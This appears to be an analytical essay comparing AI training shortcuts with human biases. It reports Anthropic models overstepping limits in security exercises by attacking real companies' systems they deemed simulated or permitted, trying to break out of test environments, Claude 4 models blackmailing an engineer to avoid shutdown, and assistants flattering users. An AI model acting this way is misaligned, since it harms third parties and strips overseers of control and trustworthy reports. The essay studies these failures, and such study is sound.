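When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model abandoned that route every time, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The simulation rule therefore explains part of the behaviour, but only together with the fact that a serious possibility of harming real people was not enough to stop the model.

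As with overconfidence, bold behaviour here could come from an inflated belief or from a low threshold for acting, and Anthropic found signs of both. Biased reasoning distorted Mythos 5's estimate of whether its target was real, and recklessness led it to require far too high a chance of a real target before it would stop. In one follow-up exchange, it put that chance at 5 percent. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent instead of stopping.

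A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task also became less effective as the model kept working. It stopped the model in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since. A simple rule about simulations would not predict this decline.

Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt inside the network, using a tool that translates its internal activity into words. In 19 percent of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output described a real system. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result only as weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

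### One rule or several

The other incidents make the simulation rule look too narrow, because only two of the four models relied on it:

| Model | How it described the systems it reached | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | A plain statement that the system was real |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognized a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
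| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator forbidding access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, but not simulated | Not tested |

Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real. Its mistake was to assume that it had permission, an assumption it almost never examined. In reruns, it took some action against the company's system about two-thirds of the time, whether or not it was given further proof that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 percent, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero.

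A broader rule, that whatever a model can reach during an exercise belongs to the exercise, would cover all four cases. The rule is true in a properly sealed test, so nothing there would discourage a model from learning it. This is only a hypothesis, and it would not explain why Mythos 5 misread so much evidence or how the models behaved when their tasks became impossible. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the set-up prevented it. The internal research model ended the task every time Anthropic offered it a way to do so without penalty soon after its target had disappeared. Having no acceptable way to stop may have contributed to both incidents.

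The internal research model also shows that a single good outcome can be weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that this model stopped when it recognized a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of reruns. In the others, it might have stopped later or continued for a long time.

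### What training contributed

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The reasoning did not become more common as training went on, as it probably would have if reinforcement learning had rewarded it. Milder forms, such as arguing that an action broke the spirit of the rules but not the letter, appeared in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and in 2.0 percent towards the end.

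This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily taught the model to reason this way, but it doesn't rule out a learned shortcut. The model could have picked up the habit in an earlier stage and kept it, as Brown and Young's agents kept their first preferences. The rate in training also can't show how the model will reason in situations that training didn't include. Anthropic is unsure how the mild forms relate to what happened in the incident.

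An experiment on the training mix provides better evidence. Anthropic had built some tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get around the obstacle. It left these tasks out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Later it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further with a wider range of them. The reasoning of each version was scored from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The average was 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the copy. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

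The impossible tasks are what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing situations. The rules "keep trying until it works" and "do what the developers would accept" usually lead to the same action on a solvable task, but to different actions when no acceptable solution exists. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that both had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

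Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the incidents. In a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also behaved better in coding tasks outside security work. When the models could complete a task only by probing or breaking out of their closed test environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

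The newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case. But a model that assumes everything is a simulation could behave the same way in such a test as one that can tell simulations from reality. Testers could distinguish the two only by using a real target, which would be irresponsible.

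## Loss aversion, overconfidence and herding in language models

A language model can acquire a bias in at least two ways. It learns by predicting text that people wrote, so it may reproduce the biases in that text. It may also develop a bias in later training if biased answers earn higher scores. A developer who wants to remove the bias needs to know its source, since changing the text would not correct a fault in the scoring.

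### Human experiments on language models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models 16 questions from experiments on people. The models came from four families (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama), and nearly all date from 2023 and 2024. Six of the questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Each model answered each question 100 times. An answer counted as human-like if it repeated the mistake that most people make. The results for the leading model in each family were:

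| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models answered the preference questions more like people and the belief questions more rationally. Claude 2, for example, gave human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two belief questions right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten.

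One preference question tests the reflection effect. In one version, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In total, both versions offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Like most people, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always avoided the gamble when it involved gains and took it when it involved losses.

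A separate question tests loss aversion. GPT-4 never showed it, Claude 3 Opus showed it in 66 percent of its answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed it in 88 percent. Llama 3 70B showed neither loss aversion nor the reflection effect. A model can therefore have the reflection effect without loss aversion, as GPT-4 did, which is another reason to treat them as separate biases.

Bini and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. Preferences may have become more human-like because developers relied more on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people like. Beliefs may have become more rational because larger models with more training data are better at finding statistical regularities.

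The questions are also famous, so the models' training data probably included discussions of them. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that recent models often refer to the economics literature when they reason about such problems. A model that recognizes an experiment may give the textbook answer, which would reveal little about how it chooses in an unfamiliar situation.

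In one attempt to correct the biases, Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people choose and told them to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers to the related questions fell by about 29 percent, which suggests that text about a bias can make it worse. Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, but the description of human choices may instead have led the models, which are trained to continue text, to produce similar choices.

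### Newer reasoning models

Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo wrote an early study of this kind in 2024. Cook and colleagues cite it as evidence that models' choices were inconsistent and that their loss aversion depended on context. The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest because many newer models are trained to reason step by step before they answer.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles, and compared their choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1. For leading conversational models, which lack reasoning training, the correlations were below 0.5. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because the researchers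 had picked gambles that people tend to get wrong. No leading model of either kind chose much like people, and the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42.

Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses made little difference to the reasoning models. This is the opposite of the trend in Bini and colleagues' preference questions, where more capable models were more likely to show human biases. But the two studies use different standards. Bini and colleagues' standard allows a consistent dislike of risk, so someone who always prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 can be rational, while Ge and colleagues' imaginary agent has no such dislike.

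To find the cause, Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of the same open models. Training in mathematical reasoning appeared to account for most of the difference. Later training on people's preferences between answers had no systematic effect. That counts against the conjecture about human feedback, although the models were fairly small and the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles.

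The study provides less evidence about loss aversion itself, because gambles involving only losses cannot isolate it. Ge and colleagues also warn against treating their fitted values as precise. They found that when models saw a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, the conversational models' choices moved much further from the highest average payoff, while the leading reasoning models' choices changed only moderately. Investors usually have past returns rather than stated odds, so a test with stated odds may make a conversational model look more reliable than it would be with real investments.

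### Tracing a bias to a stage of training

Finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show where a bias came from. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) therefore varied the training. They took two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that had completed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained each model separately on two collections of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, repeated every combination three times with different random settings, and measured 32 biases. Biases should be similar among models trained on the same instructions if the instructions create them, and among versions of the same original model if pretraining does.

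Pretraining mattered more than instructions. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means cleanly separated ones, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instructions scored 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral. A score of 0.10 is still low, so nobody could predict a model's biases with much confidence from its pretraining.

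The scores for the two biases closest to this subject are less clear. They range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as people. The bandwagon effect is the tendency to adopt a belief or action because others have.

| Pretrained model | Instructions | Loss aversion, average of three runs | Bandwagon effect, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
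| OLMo | Flan | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| T5 | Flan | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Loss aversion appears to depend on the instruction data, contrary to the overall pattern. Both models lean towards it after training on Tulu-2, and neither does after training on Flan. But the scores vary a lot between runs, from 0.02 to 0.30 for T5 with Tulu-2, and the original instruction-trained version of OLMo scored −0.02. The bandwagon scores vary too much to show whether that bias comes from the instruction data or the underlying model.

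The experiment also can't show that human text is the source of the biases. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in the text they learned from, and either difference could explain why their biases differ. Itzhak and colleagues say the mechanism is still unknown and suggest several candidates, including the choice of text and how a model splits it into pieces.

### Why guessing pays

Overconfidence was not among the 32 biases, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a clear argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for how training could produce it. They asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

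Pretraining explains why the model didn't know. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after pretraining should be at least about the share that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

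That doesn't explain why the model gave a date instead of admitting it didn't know. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

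Suppose instead that each wrong answer costs *k* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right is then worth

p − k(1 − p)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 3/4, so answering pays only above 75 percent confidence. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold is 90 percent.

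The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. On a test of 100 questions, two models might each be able to answer 60 correctly and have a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the other 40. Without a penalty, the model that always guesses scores 68 on average, and the one that answers "I don't know" scores 60. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the guessing model loses 96 points for its average of 32 errors and averages −28, while the other model still scores 60.

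Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. They want the main tests that developers compete on to do this, because a separate test for false answers would have little influence if the others still rewarded guessing.

Guessing can be worthwhile without a false belief, just as claiming a contested resource is worthwhile at even odds if its value is more than twice the harm from a fight. The grading argument therefore explains why models answer too readily, but not why their stated confidence would be 95 percent when 60 percent of their answers are right.

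### How well models judge their own accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. This suggests that at least some miscalibration comes from later training rather than from human text.

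*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports that nearly all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model only for being right, which often makes its confidence less accurate. The researchers added a penalty to the reward, the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If a model is right 60 percent of the time, saying "90 percent" gives it an average penalty of 0.33, while saying "60 percent" gives it 0.24, the lowest possible. Training on the combined reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

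Human text may still affect the confidence that a model puts into words. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. This is compatible with the GPT-4 results, which concern the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, because a model could be well calibrated in those probabilities and still overconfident in what it writes.

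Results for current models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Several did worse than a calibrated baseline that guesses at random, and two did better than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally did better, but newer models did not always beat older ones. A poor Brier score can reflect too little confidence as well as too much, and one human tester is weak evidence for how models compare with people.

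Bini and colleagues' questions on overconfidence also gave mixed results. Llama 3 70B always showed overestimation and overprecision. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro almost never showed either, while GPT-4 was overprecise about half the time. Learning from human text evidently does not always make a model overconfident.

### A human herding experiment

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino's trading experiment, using four language models in place of the original 32 financial professionals: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the experiment, a share is worth either 0 or 100 and starts at a price of 50. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or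 do nothing.

In the simpler version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following one's own signal is always best. The models did so in 61 percent of decisions and the professionals in 46 percent. In their other decisions, the models often traded on one signal but did nothing on the other. When they ignored their signals and still traded, they always traded against the crowd.

In the other version, there is only a 15 percent chance that anything has happened to change the share's value. Traders with a signal know that something has happened, but the market maker who sets the price does not. The price therefore moves too little in response to trades, and copying earlier traders can be profitable. In slides presented in June 2026 under the same title, Hansen and Lee compare the professionals, the models, and models with extra guidance on maximizing profit:

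| Share of decisions | Professionals | Models | Models with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded when it was profitable | 4% | 0% | 47% |
| Herded when it was not | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Following one's own signal was often a mistake here, although Hansen and Lee call it "rational". In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the share at 30 given a bad signal, which is what the signal alone implies, and chose to sell in that case. But three more purchases than sales put the odds of the high value at about 12.7 to 1, and a bad signal lowers them only to about 5.4 to 1. After a small allowance for traders without signals, the share would still be worth about 83, so the model should have chosen to buy.

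Without guidance, the models never herded, even though herding would have been profitable in 37 percent of their decisions. They avoided the human bias by ignoring useful information. With guidance, their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Part of this increase probably came from the models following one another, which created more situations where following was profitable.

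The models followed their signals 99 percent of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but only 51 percent of the time when the researchers swapped the colours. In a quarter of decisions with the swapped colours, the models did the opposite of what both signals indicated. They had presumably learned the colours' usual meanings from human text, and they kept applying those meanings after the instructions had reversed them.

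In comments on the study, Haoyang Liu asks whether the models avoided herding because finance professionals had helped train them not to herd. If so, their behaviour would reflect what they were taught about herding rather than reasoning about the trades. In *AI and Financial Stability*, Liu also points out that the human results date from before 2009 and that real AI traders would have little private information, since nearly everything available to them is public.

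### Bubbles and agreeing with users

Studies of simulated markets disagree. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models relied more than people do on an asset's underlying value and did not produce large bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that models showed many of the patterns known from human traders, which combined into familiar market-wide effects. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with AI traders could behave in many ways and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form.

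Traders can create a bubble without herding if they each expect past price rises to continue. These studies therefore don't refute Hansen and Lee's result, but they do make it unsafe to infer from it that markets will be stable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI traders follow other traders more when markets are under stress.

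Models can also adopt the opinions of the person they are talking to. Cook and colleagues describe work by Sharma and others in which five AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Human raters sometimes preferred such answers to correct ones, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. This fits the definition of herding, because the assistant sets aside its own information in favour of someone else's opinion. A model that doesn't copy other traders may still agree with a client who is determined to buy.

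### Copied, trained and missing biases

Of these biases, the reflection effect in conversational models is the most likely to have been copied from people. It takes the same form as in human experiments, and Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that such patterns come mainly from pretraining. The trouble with red and green is probably copied too, although it involves applying a convention too rigidly and isn't one of the three biases. The origin of loss aversion is less clear. It varies between models that learned from similar text, and what little evidence there is points to the instructions. People wrote many of those too, so models could still have copied loss aversion from people, but after pretraining.

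Training rewards lead models to guess too often and cause at least part of their overconfidence. They probably also lead models to agree with users, though this tendency depends on people's preference for agreement as well. These biases can therefore resemble human ones without being copied from human text.

The four models that Hansen and Lee tested did not herd after other traders, and the leading reasoning models showed little of the reflection effect. In the reasoning models, training seems to have removed a bias that pretraining alone might have left in place. Hansen and Lee's result is less encouraging, because their models made the opposite mistake and gave other people's trades too little weight. A short set of instructions was enough to make these models follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so how much AI traders herd may depend largely on what their operators tell them.

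## Whether trained shortcuts misfire in the same way as human biases

A language model that learned the reflection effect from human text has copied a human bias, so the resemblance is weak evidence about whether training and evolution go wrong in the same way. Shortcuts that AI systems learn without copying humans are a better test, and the five premises apply to them as well as to human biases.

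### Evolution and training as sources of rules

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) compares natural selection with the algorithms that train neural networks. Both search through many possible designs for ones that do well by some measure. For natural selection, that measure is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves. Most organisms follow heuristics that selection favoured, but humans also make plans to reach goals, and these goals differ from selection's measure. Few people care how common their genes are, and some choose to have no children.

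Training might likewise produce a network that searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal might match the training score only under training conditions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it has learned to seek red things, it will skilfully go to the wrong place when the doors are blue, much as the CoinRun agent later ran past the coin. They describe the comparison with evolution, in a footnote, as only an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch is possible.

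The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the analogy is misleading. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that selection acts on the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, just as training code sets up how a network learns. A brain stores what it learns in the connections between its neurons, and a network stores it in adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights directly, whereas selection has very little direct influence on what a brain learns. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope roughly estimates that a brain adjusts itself 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once.

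On this view, people today are new learners who grew up in modern conditions with an inherited way of learning, rather than ancestral humans who moved to a city. Ancestral and modern humans therefore resemble two networks trained on different data, whereas deployment puts a network that has already been trained into new conditions. Yudkowsky, who argues that AI is almost certain to end humanity, uses ice cream as an example of evolved tastes misfiring, since no ancestral food combined so much sugar, salt and fat. Pope replies that people come to want ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, which he admits isn't always easy.

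Pope's objection works well for people but less well for mayflies. A mayfly probably inherits its rule about polarized light, so a mayfly on a road is much like a trained network in new conditions. For human biases, the objection depends on whether people inherit or learn them. The evidence on the endowment effect and on investors' confidence favoured learning, and Pope considers learning within a lifetime a more informative comparison than evolution. A trader who learned to buy boldly in a rising market and then faces a falling one resembles a deployed AI system more closely than any early human does.

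### Inspecting the past environment

Developers choose the environment in which an AI system learns, and they can examine it afterwards or change it and train the system again. Nobody can go back to the environment of early humans and measure how often they had food to spare.

In tests with fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. The training meant to make the models behave well might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Training in other skills might have encouraged it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from text.

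The evidence pointed mainly to a gap in the safety training, most of which used ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools such as email. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which would be surprising if rewards had caused it. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced it, even with no change to the later training. In one of the tests, the model misbehaved more when its instructions gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that the models treated the tests as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in science fiction.

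These experiments would be impossible for loss aversion, because they would require raising one human population near starvation and another with plenty of food, then comparing their descendants. The results also suggest that Pope's advice not to reward bad actions is insufficient, since a model can misbehave in situations where training never rewarded misbehavior.

Still, developers can overlook a problem in data they can inspect. The developer whose program learned to detect leaves could look at every photograph of an insect on a leaf, but someone had to think of checking whether the leaves mattered. Anthropic found the gap in its safety training only after the models had misbehaved. It may also be getting harder to identify the learned rule by examining the model itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier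 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Simple rules under changing conditions

Premise 3 requires a change in the feature that a rule relied on. A rule that relies on fewer features might seem less exposed to change, and Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that using less information can make predictions more accurate. Their argument rests on a trade-off between what statisticians call bias and variance. Bias in this sense is how far a rule's predictions are off on average, across all the samples of data it might have learned from. Variance measures how much the predictions would differ from one sample to another. The expected squared error of a prediction is

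bias² + variance

plus random noise that no rule could predict. A flexible rule can fit more of the real patterns, which lowers its bias, but it also fits accidents in the sample, which raises its variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this by fitting polynomials of increasing degree to a set of data. A higher degree lets the curve bend more often, so it passes closer to the points it was fitted to but may predict new points worse.

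An invented example shows when each kind of rule does better. A baker wants to predict the daily sales of ten shops. The shops' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 loaves, and each shop's daily sales vary around its average with a standard deviation of 20. For each shop, the baker can predict the average of all ten shops, that shop's own average, or its latest daily figure. The table gives the expected squared error, leaving out the random variation in the sales being predicted. In the last two columns, the baker calculated the averages from 40 days of sales, and conditions then changed before the latest figure was recorded.

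| Rule | 4 days of data | 40 days of data | Shops swap averages at random | Every shop sells 40 fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all shops | 35 | 26 | 26 | 1,626 |
| Each shop's own average | 100 | 10 | 60 | 1,610 |
| Each shop's latest figure | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

With four days of data, the average of all shops has a squared bias of 25, because it ignores the differences between shops, and a variance of 10. Each shop's own average has no bias but a variance of 100. With 40 days of data, each shop's own average does better, but it loses that advantage if the differences between shops change, because it relies on them. If sales fall everywhere, both averages fail badly, and the best rule uses only the latest figure.

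Google Flu Trends, which used a complex algorithm to estimate the spread of flu from people's searches, is a real case of this kind. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared it with a rule that uses only one number, the most recent figure for the share of doctor visits related to flu, and predicts that this week's share will be the same. The rule forecast more accurately than Google's system from March 2007 to August 2015. According to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, Google's system underestimated flu in the summer of 2009, when swine flu broke out unexpectedly. Google then updated it for the first time, made two more updates in later years and closed it in 2015.

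Simple rules don't always work better than detailed ones after conditions change. The economist Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, warns against confusing simplicity with adaptability. In the bakery example, the average of all shops is also a simple rule, but it does slightly worse than the detailed one when sales fall everywhere. The latest figure does well because it contains nothing from before the change.

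Many shortcuts are simple but not adaptable. A mayfly follows a simple rule and still lays its eggs on asphalt. The CoinRun agent's rule was about as simple as a rule for that game could be. More data of the same kind would not have helped that agent, because more data reduces variance, and the error a shortcut causes after the environment changes is mostly statistical bias. Other networks trained on the same levels are therefore likely to make the same error.

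### What retraining changes

A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed until its developers train it again. It can learn within a conversation, as Hansen and Lee's AI traders did when short instructions led them to follow the crowd, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. In this respect it is less adaptable than a person, who keeps learning. Pope expects comparisons with evolution to make AI look too unpredictable, because separately trained learners usually differ more than one learner does across two settings. But separate training also gives modern humans a chance to adjust to modern conditions, which a finished network doesn't get.

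Developers can retrain a small model in less than an hour, which is far faster than genetic selection or a trader's years of practice. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether retraining removes a bad rule or only corrects it in the situations the new training covers.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the blackmail tests, in which the AI always behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

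Examples that looked less like the test worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these examples reduced misbehaviour in the tests as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice also mattered. Before the training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

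Released models showed the same difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Similarly, KataGo learned to beat the attacks it practised against but lost to new variations.

Lindsey warns more broadly that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalizes poorly. He writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

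Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten failings in a model, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best corrections also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent had to improve scores on several tests at once, which discourages corrections that suit only one. These results may be compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues, because a correction for deception could work on new tests of deception without reducing other kinds of misbehaviour.

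So a trained rule can persist after retraining in situations the retraining did not cover. The same may be true of List's experienced traders, if practice removed their reluctance to swap but not their loss aversion.

### Copies that fail together

Premise 5 is easier to check for AI systems than for people, because researchers can build the alternative and run both versions on the same tests. How much harm a misfire does depends partly on how many systems share it. Millions of conversations may use the same weights, so whatever misleads a model in one of them is likely to mislead it in others.

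Using models from different companies may give only limited protection against errors, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another set, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

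Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also agree on them more often than chance. The pattern among accurate models still matters, because if every buyer picks one of the most accurate models, the models in use will tend to make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). If all the firms used the same ranking, 75 percent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20 percent. Part of the gap between 0.3 and 20 percent is not error, because some applicants suit the job less well and any sensible ranking would place them low.

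Forecasts are also highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by

(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

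Averaging three forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 removes 53 percent of the squared error. Averaging the three AI models removes only about 15 percent, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 23 percent.

A majority vote among models also fails to correct errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Weaker models in the vote could explain part of this result, but if 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

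In Brennan and Lo's terms, shared errors turn idiosyncratic risk into systematic risk. This is an inference rather than a finding of these studies, and it has limits. Mixed behaviour wins in Brennan and Lo's model because populations grow by multiplying, but the harm from most AI errors does not multiply. If a model gives two users the same false birthday, neither is harmed more because the other received it too. Using a variety of models, some less accurate, is worth the extra errors only when simultaneous failures do disproportionate harm, as they could if many AI traders sold at once.

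Developers can correct all identical copies of an AI system with a single update, an advantage that a population of people or mayflies lacks. But if the correction is narrow, every copy keeps the same remaining fault.

### What each side would accept as evidence

Pope and his critics disagree about whether evolution should count as evidence about AI at all. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* concerns a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become far more capable and methods of aligning them stop working. Pope argues that if we understand what caused a similar jump in human abilities, and AI development lacks that cause, we should ignore the human case when forecasting AI. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which is no evidence that other companies' cars will explode. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution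 Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from comparable cases.

Pope's test is reasonable, but when applied to shortcuts, it partly supports the comparison. The cause he identifies, a succession of new learners who each start from scratch, is missing from ordinary AI training. But evolution and AI training share another cause, which is that the past environment contained too few situations in which the good rule and the bad one led to different results. Before there were roads, selection did little to favour mayflies that could tell water from asphalt. Similarly, CoinRun's training did not reward going for the coin over going to the end of the level.

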